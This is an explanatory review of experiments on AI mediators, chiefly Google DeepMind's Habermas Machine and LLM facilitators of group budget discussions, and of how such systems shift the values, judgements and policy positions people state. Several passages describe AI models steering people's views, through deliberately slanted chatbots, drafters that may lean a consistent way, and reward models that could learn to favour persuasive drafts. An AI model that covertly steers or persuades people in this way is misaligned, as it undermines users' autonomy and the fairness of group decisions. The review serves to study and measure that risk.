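# How AI mediators shape the values people state: evidence from deliberation, reflection and persuasion experiments

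## How an AI mediator's effect on stated values is measured

An AI mediator is a language model that drafts, chairs, questions, edits or argues while people form or state a view. Experiments on such systems test whether two people who start out alike reach different endpoints after reflecting with differently designed mediators. If they do, part of the result of a public consultation, or of thinking something over with a chatbot, comes from whoever set up the mediator. Mediator design here means everything the organiser chooses: the model, its instructions, what it may say, and the rule for selecting its output. The endpoint is the position a person or group reports at the end of the process.

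A language model is a program that developers first train on a vast amount of writing to predict how a text continues. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a next-word prediction machine. Further training turns it into an assistant. In preference training, people judge which of several answers they like better, and developers adjust the model towards that kind of answer. The organiser of an experiment then usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that participants normally never see.

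The choice of model matters even before anyone writes a prompt. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from American surveys to three families of models before and after their later training. The models answered near the political centre before this training, with one partial exception, and all three families answered close to where strong Democrats do afterwards. The training combined preference training with imitation of example answers, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Testing whether users adopt these leanings requires an experiment on people.

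### Roles and design choices

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with the help of language models and found 17 recurring patterns in how designers divide tasks between person and model. Five roles cover most of the research on values.

A drafter, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, takes what each member of a group has written and returns a shared text. Someone must choose how many drafts the model generates and the rule for selecting one. A rule that weights every member's predicted preference equally can select a different draft than a rule based only on the most dissatisfied member.

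A facilitator posts messages into a live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave one model two prompts. It summarised the discussion under the first prompt, while under the second it checked for a list of conversational problems, such as people agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and stepped in when it detected one.

A reflection partner talks with one person, often before a group meets. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, told theirs to stay neutral, to help people separate what they know from what they assume, and to keep each reply to two or three sentences. This is non-directive AI, meaning a model told to help people think without recommending a view. The organiser still makes choices about such a model, and Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting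 the Value Compass*, point out that even a model that recommends nothing selects which considerations to raise and how much room to give each. In their study, which used a single prompt, the typical first reply was 87 words from Gemini and 191 from Claude.

An editor rewrites or completes a person's own text, so the design choice is which words to offer. An advocate argues for a side, and the organiser chooses that side and how hard the advocate pushes. The roles can overlap. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators often restated a split of the money that one member had proposed, which is close to drafting, and the restatement may have given an outlying proposal more weight than it had when only one participant was proposing it.

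### Three kinds of stated values

Stated values are what people report about what matters or what is right, and the experiments do not all ask about the same thing.

Value priorities are the relative weights people give to broad goals, such as personal success and care for others. Rahman and colleagues measured them with a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, in which people read short portraits and rate from 1 to 6 how much each resembles them. The researchers then subtract each person's average rating, because someone who answers 5 throughout has expressed the same priorities as someone who answers 3 throughout. But after this adjustment, one value's score can rise only if others fall. In this study, the adjusted score for concern for others dropped while people's raw ratings of it hardly changed.

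A moral judgement is a verdict on a particular case. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A policy position is support for or opposition to a proposal. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used 65 policy proposals, which participants discussed with a chatbot and rated from 0 to 10.

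A shift in one of these need not bring a shift in another, because people's views on a policy depend on several values and on their beliefs about the facts. Someone can come to care more about personal success and still oppose the same tax cut, or stop supporting a policy after learning what it costs without changing their priorities. Related moral judgments can also shift by different amounts. In Teng and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of how wrong an act was moved toward the chatbot's view, but their ratings of how severely to punish it did so only weakly and inconsistently. The prompt had targeted only the first rating. Rahman and colleagues also had people write advice on a dilemma but did not score which way the advice leaned, so their finding concerns priorities and does not show whether anyone's verdict changed.

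### Convergence and direction

Suppose three people rate their support for a policy at 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale. After discussing it with mediator A, they all report 5. With mediator B, they would all have reported 7. With mediator C, they would have reported 6, 7 and 8, each moving up two points while their disagreement stayed the same.

| | Positions | Average | Gap between the furthest apart |
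|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2 |
| After mediator A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After mediator B | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| After mediator C | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 2 |

Convergence is a fall in the distance between members' positions, whatever the direction, and A and B show the same amount of it. A directional shift is a movement of the members' average position towards one side, which is the same in B and C. A researcher who recorded only agreement would report that A and B work equally well and miss that they led to different decisions.

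Steering is a directional shift that the mediator caused, whether or not anyone intended it. The table alone does not show which mediator steered, because it does not show where the three would have ended up by talking among themselves. If they would have reached 7, then A rather than B did the steering, by keeping the average where it started, at 5.

Average positions have also shifted in real experiments without a significant increase in agreement. Parisi and colleagues found no significant change in how much groups agreed on dividing a charity budget, but the share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one of the facilitators than with none. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, average positions moved and the spread of opinion grew slightly.

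Mediators A and B also illustrate path dependence, which means that an endpoint depends on the route taken as well as on the starting point and the facts. If B had told the group something true and relevant that A left out, that information alone might explain the different endpoints. Path dependence matters to philosophers because some of them define what a person really values as the outcome of ideal reflection, a hypothetical process of informed, careful thought. This definition gives each person a single set of values only if all careful routes lead to the same outcome, or if there is some reason to prefer one route over the others.

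### What each comparison identifies

Researchers cannot test two mediators on the same person from the same starting point, because the first conversation changes the person. Instead, they compare groups of people, and what they learn depends on which groups they compare.

The most common comparison is between people who use a mediator and a control group who don't, and what the control group does instead matters. Li and colleagues showed theirs an irrelevant seven-minute video. They also had a third group answer similar reflection questions in writing, which helps to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of stopping to think. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with the same models about travel. Half of their topics concerned chatbots, so merely using one might have changed people's views. Rahman and colleagues gave their control group a fixed AI-written text to read,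 to isolate the effect of conversation. However, the conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time remains a possible explanation.

Even with a good control, this comparison tests only one mediator design. It can show that the mediator shifted stated values by two points, for example, but not whether a mediator with a different design would have produced the same shift. To measure the effect of design, researchers have to compare mediators that are designed differently.

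One method is to compare mediators with each other. Parisi and colleagues did this twice, first with three models under one prompt and then with two prompts on one model. This method cannot detect an effect that all the mediators share. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, so comparing the three shows very little difference, and the shift appears only in comparison with the control. Since developers train many commercial models on similar text and with similar methods, finding no difference between models is weak evidence that none of them steers people's stated values.

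Another way is to compare a neutral mediator with a slanted one. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. The comparison isolates the effect of the slant if the neutral model really is neutral. In this experiment, the supposedly neutral model shifted some participants towards liberal positions, which left little room for the liberal model to show a further effect.

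Comparing models with opposite slants avoids the need for a neutral point, because the effect is the difference between where the two groups end up. For each topic, Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a conservative-leaning model, a liberal-leaning one, a balanced one or none, and also randomized whether a leaning model was instructed to argue its side. Teng and colleagues also pushed people both ways, but chose the direction based on each person's initial rating. People who rated an act above 5 got a chatbot that argued for leniency, and people who rated it below 5 got one that argued for strictness. The two groups therefore started from different ratings. Both were also pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people are asked again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.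 The steady ratings in their control condition are weaker evidence against it, because they began at an average of 5.4, already near the middle.

Experiments that deliberately slant an AI mediator show how far a design can shift the values people state. The effect of an ordinary, well-meant design is a separate quantity and is probably smaller.

### Randomisation and the size of an effect

Comparing mediators requires the people in each condition to be alike at the start. Randomisation, or letting chance decide who gets which mediator, makes them alike on average, both in characteristics the researchers measured and in those they did not. People who drop out afterwards can upset this balance. Of the 1,465 people Li and colleagues recruited, 1,173 finished in complete groups, and the researchers found no detectable difference in losses between conditions. Three people who have just talked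 together do not give three independent answers, so for group outcomes the 1,173 participants count as 391 observations.

To compare results from different scales, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. If both are 2 points and the averages differ by 1 point, d is 0.5. Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large effects, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns against using these values rigidly. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites lower values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology. Li and colleagues found a d of 0.31 on a score for discussion quality, which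 they interpret to mean that about 62% of the groups that had used the AI scored above the median control group.

Values of d from different studies are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different measures of spread. Teng and colleagues report a d of 1.576 for a rise in average immorality ratings from 3.19 to 4.44. Applying the formula above to their published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.95, which is still large but much smaller than the reported value.

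### Uncertainty and null results

A 95% confidence interval expresses how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*). Loosely, a wide interval means that the data fit many different effects. By convention, researchers call a result significant when data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

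A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small or too noisy to find one. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. The cutoff for significance can also separate similar results arbitrarily. In an experiment with 83 people in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that always disagreed led 59% of its users to change their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. The 28-point difference was significant and the 26-point difference was not. This does not show that the disagreeing chatbot changed more opinions than the balanced one but not more than the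 one that always agreed, because the two differences are nearly the same size.

Researchers can report which effects their data exclude. Rahman and colleagues state that their comparison among the three chatbots could reliably detect a gap of 0.372 scale points. The largest gap they observed was 0.145, so they could easily have missed a real difference twice that size. Aldahoul and colleagues went further and registered in advance the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no movement and higher numbers mean movement towards the model's side. For models without instructions to argue, the ratio was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.17. This null result is informative because the whole interval is below the smallest meaningful value of about 1.56. The comparison between their balanced chatbot and no conversation is less conclusive. The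 ratio was 1.03, but its 90% interval reached 1.27, just above the 1.25 they had set as the smallest meaningful effect for a single condition.

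## Trials in which AI drafts a group's shared statement

Most research on AI drafters builds on the experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024), which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. The team named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The system runs on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 that is now several generations old, so its prose is a poor guide to what a current system could write. But the team recorded people's positions before and after the process, which few studies of AI drafting have done.

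### From private opinions to a group statement

The members of a group, usually five, never talk to one another. They begin by rating how far they agree with positions such as "taxes are too high". For each question, they then have five minutes to write their own view in private, in a paragraph that averaged 65 words. The machine drafts several candidate statements for the whole group, and the members rate and rank them. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank these too, then choose between the top-ranked first draft and the top-ranked revision. One question takes about 15 minutes. After three questions, members rate their agreement with the same positions again, and this last rating is the endpoint.

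Human mediators call this arrangement caucus mediation. The mediator hears each party separately and then proposes something all of them might accept. This spares people the social pressure of a face-to-face argument. It also means that members learn each other's views only through the drafter.

Inside the machine, a generative model first writes 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model, a program that predicts how much a given person will like a given text, then takes in the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score r. The developers fitted these scores to real rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

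P(member prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If candidate A scores one point higher than candidate B, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is 73%. The program uses the scores to predict how each member would rank the candidates, then combines these rankings by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. The method compares candidates in pairs by how many members prefer each, and uses the strength of the victories to resolve cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

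People vote only on statements that have already won a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. If the reward model mispredicts a member's preferences, the statement that member would have ranked first can drop out before anyone sees it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. They suggest showing members the predictions made about them so they can correct errors.

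### The forerunner, and who decides what counts as a good draft

Much of the same team had built a simpler version two years earlier. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked 3,211 people in 746 groups for their opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model drafted group statements from these opinions, and participants rated the drafts for quality and for how far they agreed with them. The researchers trained the drafting model further on drafts rated highly for quality, and trained a reward model on the agreement ratings. Groups preferred the resulting drafts to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla model more than 70% of the time. When participants also rated the other members' opinions, they rated their favourite draft above their favourite opinion 65%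 of the time. On questions that had divided a group, every member at least mildly agreed with a draft in 40.8% of rounds.

This earlier system had no critiques and no simulated election. It combined the predicted agreement of each member, u_i, into a single score for the group:

W = [(1/n) × Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The organiser chooses α, which sets how much weight unhappy members get. At α = 0 the score is the plain average. As α grows, the score approaches the agreement of the least satisfied member. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so a version based on multiplying the scores replaces it.) For example, one draft might get 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 from a group, and another 4 from everyone. The first has a higher average (5 against 4) but a lower minimum (1 against 4).

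In principle, the choice of α determines whose dissatisfaction matters. But when Bakker and colleagues tested different rules on people, they detected no change in either the average or the lowest agreement in the group. They note that drafts selected by the average already did well with the most reluctant members. The 16 drafts, all from one model, may also have been too similar for the rule to matter, in which case it could make a difference with a more varied set.

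For some drafts, the researchers withheld the opinions of one or two of a group's five members from the AI without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale than members whose opinions were included (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same. An organiser who filtered the input could therefore produce a statement that everyone found well written but that served some members better than others.

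Even with all the opinions included, a drafter has many choices about what the statement says. In an example that the researchers picked at random from those on divisive questions, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits generally, because of pollution and accidents. Another thought the high limits were fine but wanted some of the low ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third was mostly content. The draft described current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near schools and for educating drivers about fuel use and pollution. It left out the reductions that two of the three had asked for and added driver education, which nobody had requested.

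For the Habermas Machine, the developers repeated the training with 2,473 people and 1,630 questions, and replaced the group score with rankings. Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling is directly comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

### Which statements people preferred

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one randomly chosen member as the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator, with no critique stage. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

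Because the same people judged both texts, differences in recruitment cannot explain the result. Length explains at most part of it. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but no different in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. The human mediators were paid amateurs rather than professionals, and the machine's 56% is a modest lead over them.

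The critiques also improved the drafts. Across three further cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the first 64% to 68% of the time. People tend to value what they have worked on, which could explain this preference, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but a machine wrote some of the new drafts without them. The groups ranked those drafts below the ones that used the critiques.

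### Where people ended up

Participants could like a text without changing their positions, so the researchers measured positions separately. They used an index of group agreement, the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main cohorts, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

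An eight-point average rise is smaller than it may sound, because the index rises 40 points when one member of a five-person group switches from the minority to the majority. That is roughly one net switch in every five rounds.

The index also does not quite measure convergence, because it depends on which side of neutral each member is on and not on how far apart members are. Suppose a group's ratings on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral, are 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5. If every member moves up two points, the index rises from 20 to 100 although the members are as far apart as before. If a group instead moves from 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7 to 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, its members are much closer together but the index stays at 20. Some of the reported rise could therefore come from people shifting across the midpoint in the same direction.

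Participants' own reports suggest that the process helped many of them express their views more than it changed those views. They reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of rounds and not changing in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. These figures imply that in at least 26.9% of rounds, people reported no change but still preferred the group statement. The longer, better organised statement may have expressed their view more fully than what they had typed in five minutes. Or it may have changed how they understood their view without their noticing, which these questions could not detect.

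The main evidence that the mediator caused the rise in agreement comes from a comparison cohort of 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement. Their agreement index fell by 0.5 points, with a standard error of about one point. The resulting 95% interval, roughly −2.5 to 1.5, excludes rises as large as those in the three main cohorts.

However, the researchers recruited this cohort separately and did not randomly assign people to it or to the machine, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The comparison cohort also skipped the critique stage and so spent less time thinking and writing about each question. The claim about endpoints depends on this comparison between cohorts, while the study's careful experiments compared human with machine statements, and drafts with and without critiques, only on which text people preferred.

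The missing critiques are a less likely explanation because groups in the trial with human mediators, which also had no critique stage, converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human's statement won. According to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplement, human mediators and the machine raised group agreement by about the same amount. Tessler and colleagues take this similarity to mean that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than anything specific to the AI.

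That reading is plausible, and it would mean that the procedure produces the effect, as people submit opinions in private, receive one text presented as speaking for all of them, and move towards it. But the evidence is exploratory. Members saw both statements in every round, so they had read the AI's statement even when the human's won. The rounds a human won may also have been easier, and the group would have come together anyway. Groups that saw only a human's statement would have made a cleaner test.

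Even if the procedure brings people together no matter who writes the text, the AI could still have a large influence, because the drafter decides what position the shared statement takes.

### How much weight the minority got

To measure where each group statement stood on its question, the researchers used a standard language tool to convert every text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree", and located every opinion and group statement along it. In 96% of cases the group statement fell within the range of its members' opinions. They then asked what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's location.

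On a scale where the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's are at 1, the first drafts averaged 0.71. This gave the minority a weight of 0.29, equal to its average share of group members. After the critiques, the minority's weight rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03). The paper's explanation is that the first drafts appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the revisions made concessions.

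Although the statements gave minorities slightly more than their share of the space, group members on balance moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, and average ratings shifted towards the majority's side. These findings are compatible because a statement at 0.64 is still on the majority's side of the middle, and people may find a text easier to accept when it gives weight to their objections.

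The proportional weighting may not carry over to other AI drafters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one. That study measured how well a summary represented each person rather than a location on a line, its models worked from 1,000 opinions instead of five, and they had no simulated election in which a minority could vote a draft down. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

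### The citizens' assembly and the test for bias

In April and May 2023, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits for such assemblies, had selected them to match the UK population. The assembly met for an hour in each of three weeks, without the expert testimony that real assemblies usually hear. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

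| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

There is some evidence of a shared shift on five of the nine questions. It is strong for prison and asylum (p < 0.001) but weaker for the other three, and with nine questions tested, a significant result by chance would not be surprising. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise was not significant.

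Good deliberation could produce shifts like these by leading different groups to the same conclusion, as Habermas proposed, but so could a drafter that nudged every group the same way. Four of the five shifts went towards positions that the British left tends to favour, but the rise in national pride and the movement on childcare did not, so a simple left-wing lean does not fit the results well, though a lean that varied by topic would. Because every group used the machine, the results don't show how far people would have moved after thinking about the questions alone for 15 minutes.

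To test whether the AI steered groups, Tessler and colleagues calculated, for each group and question, the share of the AI's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then checked whether more members changed their view to that side when the share was higher. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). They conclude in the paper's summary that the shifts were "not attributable to biases in the AI".

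The estimate is too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion. A 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.11 ± 1.98 × 0.07, or about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, as their descriptions imply, a slope of 0.25 would mean that the share of a group changing its view is 25 percentage points higher when all the statements lean towards "agree" than when none do. Going from an even balance of statements to all of them leaning towards "agree" would raise that share by half as much, 12.5 points. Support for easier asylum entry rose by 12 points, so the data are compatible both with no steering and with enough steering to account for that whole rise.

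A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not solve the more serious problem that slant was not assigned at random. Suppose two people in a group have excellent arguments for admitting more asylum seekers. Their arguments will probably pull the statement towards "agree" and probably persuade other members who read them there. Slant and opinion change would then be correlated even if the machine had added nothing of its own.

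The test could also miss a real slant. If the machine leaned the same way by the same amount in every group, the slope could be zero even though every group was being steered, because the test depends on variation between groups. The measure of slant is also noisy, which tends to pull the estimated slope towards zero. A text's location on the line explained only 41% of the variation in individual participants' ratings. Nor can the measure detect a slant that comes from which arguments a statement mentions. The same weaknesses apply to a similar test the researchers used to check whether groups moved towards the majority simply because more of the statements favoured it (slope 0.058, standard error 0.07).

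An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly assigning groups to drafters with opposite leanings and comparing where the groups end up. Slanted drafters are a realistic concern, since *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found consistent directional slants in several families of models when they drafted or edited text on contested topics.

### Approval as the target, agreement as the goal

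Critics have mostly accepted the study's numbers and objected to the machine's purpose. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces and what it means for people's autonomy. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and a system that optimises for it may conflict with the kind of free communication he had in mind. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the norms built into the design, including assumptions about what good deliberation is and what role participants have.

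Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024. They wrote that people may endorse a group statement because they think it came from a fair process, not because it matches their own view, and that a plurality of views may remain afterwards. Their 2026 paper develops the reply by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees. It serves as a proposal for further discussion, and participants can reject it.

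This reply answers well the charge that the AI makes groups look unanimous when they are not, but it is less convincing about where participants' own views end up. Participants' ratings of their own positions had moved afterwards, which need not have happened if they accepted the statements only for the sake of the conversation. The reply also describes what a statement could contain, while the training rewards whatever people rank highly. A statement that describes a disagreement accurately will win only if members prefer it to a warmly worded statement of shared belief.

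Training on approval has another problem. People rank a statement after reading it, so a draft can score well because it matches what they already thought or because reading it changed their minds. The rankings do not distinguish these cases, so a reward model trained on them could learn to score persuasive drafts higher, even if nobody intended it. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This suggests that they were not coerced, but the surveys could have missed persuasion, which does not usually feel like pressure.

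The more familiar worry is that a system rewarded for approval will write something too vague for anyone to object to. Tessler and colleagues concede that optimising for endorsement might yield short, bland statements in very large groups, but say that the statements in their small groups were informative. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) offer some independent evidence in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. To measure ambiguity, they ask raters whether a text permits or prohibits each of a set of concrete cases. If x is the average share of "permits" verdicts on a case, the case's ambiguity is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when raters split 80 to 20, and 1 when they split evenly. The text's score is the average over all cases.

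The researchers expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is evidence against vagueness as an easy way to win approval, but language models simulated the raters, and the researchers had checked the simulated ratings against human judgments in only one policy area.

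Other objections concern fairness. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that the simulated election gives each member an equal vote even though some people have more to lose from a decision than others. The people most affected by asylum policy, for example, would rarely take part. The 2026 paper notes that an organiser could change the voting rule to amplify some voices, but that would give the organiser another decision that affects where the group ends up. The paper also acknowledges that the machine assumes members give their opinions sincerely. A member who learned how it works might misstate an opinion to move the draft towards what they want.

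*Computation and Deliberation*, a CACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Caucus mediation removes most of that side. Tessler and colleagues agree that it largely lacks trust and empathy between participants, and say it is an open empirical question whether people need them to accept and carry out an agreement over the long term.

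### Attempts to vary the drafter

No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with people randomly assigned to different AI drafters. The assembly reproduced the main findings in a representative sample, but the same team ran it with the same machine. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that there was "relatively little" empirical work on how well such systems perform.

The original study did compare its reward model with one newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was prompted but not specially trained. Gemini predicted people's rankings less accurately than the much smaller reward model did. According to the LessWrong explainer, this tested how well Gemini judges statements, which is only a proxy for how well it writes them. The result therefore shows the value of training on people's actual rankings, but not what positions groups would have reached with Gemini's drafts.

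Later studies have compared ways of producing the statement, but they used simulated people or AI judges. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares methods that build a statement piece by piece with the Habermas Machine's own output, using opinions from the Habermas Machine's public data. It scores each statement by how improbable it is under a language model conditioned on the opinion of the worst-served member. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate on their behalf. They used ten methods to produce statements for each of ten deliberations from the platform, and had two language models score the results. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on.

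If human readers respond as those AI judges did, an organiser who picks a drafting method is also choosing between a text that everyone recognises as theirs and one that commits the group to something. In the same study, opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about their users resembled each other more than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. A drafter that works from such opinions may be starting from the model's views rather than the users'.

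Theorists have returned to the voting rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a guarantee called the proportional veto core. Under it, a subgroup can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible alternatives, and larger subgroups need a smaller share. This would protect minorities through the voting rule itself, whereas the original machine relied on their critiques. Bakker and colleagues' null result is a reason to test such a rule on people before expecting it to change much.

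The nearest trial with human participants is about disputes, not values. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares an AI mediator, a human participant acting as mediator, and no mediator in a dispute between a seller and a buyer who wants a refund. An AI plays the buyer with fixed priorities, so every seller faces the same opponent in all three conditions. This consistency would make the setup well suited to research on shared statements. The mediator also joins a live conversation, as in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, where AI facilitators produced no significant gain in consensus.

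## Trials with an AI facilitator in live group discussion

Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine left groups less divided, although their members never talked to one another. A facilitator takes part in the conversation, so it can also affect the result by drawing attention to one proposal, asking a quiet member for a view, or treating a question as settled. Parisi and colleagues ran the clearest trial of this role. They varied both the model and its instructions, and the groups decided how to allocate real money.

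### Dividing a charity budget

In November 2025 the researchers recruited groups of three strangers to divide $7,200 among nine charities, ranging from Clean Ocean Action to humanitarian aid for Sudan. Each group discussed every charity once, in three rounds of three charities. In each round, members privately chose a percentage split, had five minutes to discuss it by text chat, then privately chose a final split, which is the endpoint. Participants knew that closer agreement would give their group's decision more weight in the real donations.

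Study 1 had 204 participants in 68 groups and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three models received the same short prompt, with instructions to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. The study had no condition without a facilitator.

Study 2 had 675 participants in 225 groups and used only Gemini. It compared three conditions: no facilitator, Gemini with a summarising prompt, and Gemini with a principle-guided prompt. The principle-guided prompt listed six problems to watch for, such as one member staying silent or the group getting stuck between two options, and gave a remedy for each. Both prompts included instructions for the model to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of its own. In both studies, every group went through all three of that study's conditions, one per round, in random order.

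### Agreement with and without a facilitator

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when people give identical answers and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They converted it to a score from 0 to 100 (25 + 75α, with negative results set to 0), so chance-level agreement scores 25.

| Facilitator | Score before | Score after | Average rise (standard error) |
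|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-5 mini | 50.2 | 67.5 | 17.3 (4.1) |
| Study 1: Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.9 | 71.8 | 27.9 (4.2) |
| Study 1: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2 | 70.5 | 26.2 (4.2) |
| Study 2: none | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 (2.2) |
| Study 2: summarising | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 (2.0) |
| Study 2: principle-guided | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 (2.0) |

The rise in agreement did not differ significantly between conditions. It was slightly smaller with the principle-guided facilitator than without a facilitator. For the summarising facilitator, a rough 95% interval for the benefit runs from −3 to +9 points, which is consistent with a modest gain but not a large one. This interval does not account for the same groups taking part in each condition.

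Parisi and colleagues suggest that the task left little to improve. Without a facilitator, the median score at the end of the discussion was already 100, and a facilitator could not increase agreement in a group that would have agreed completely anyway. The researchers also write that groups often started from high agreement, but their figures put the starting score at only about 50.

But this explanation covers only some of the groups. Without a facilitator, the quarter of groups that agreed least finished at 72 or lower, so they had plenty of room to agree more. That cutoff was 69 with the summarising facilitator and 57 with the principle-guided one, so neither facilitator seems to have raised agreement among the groups that had the most room for it.

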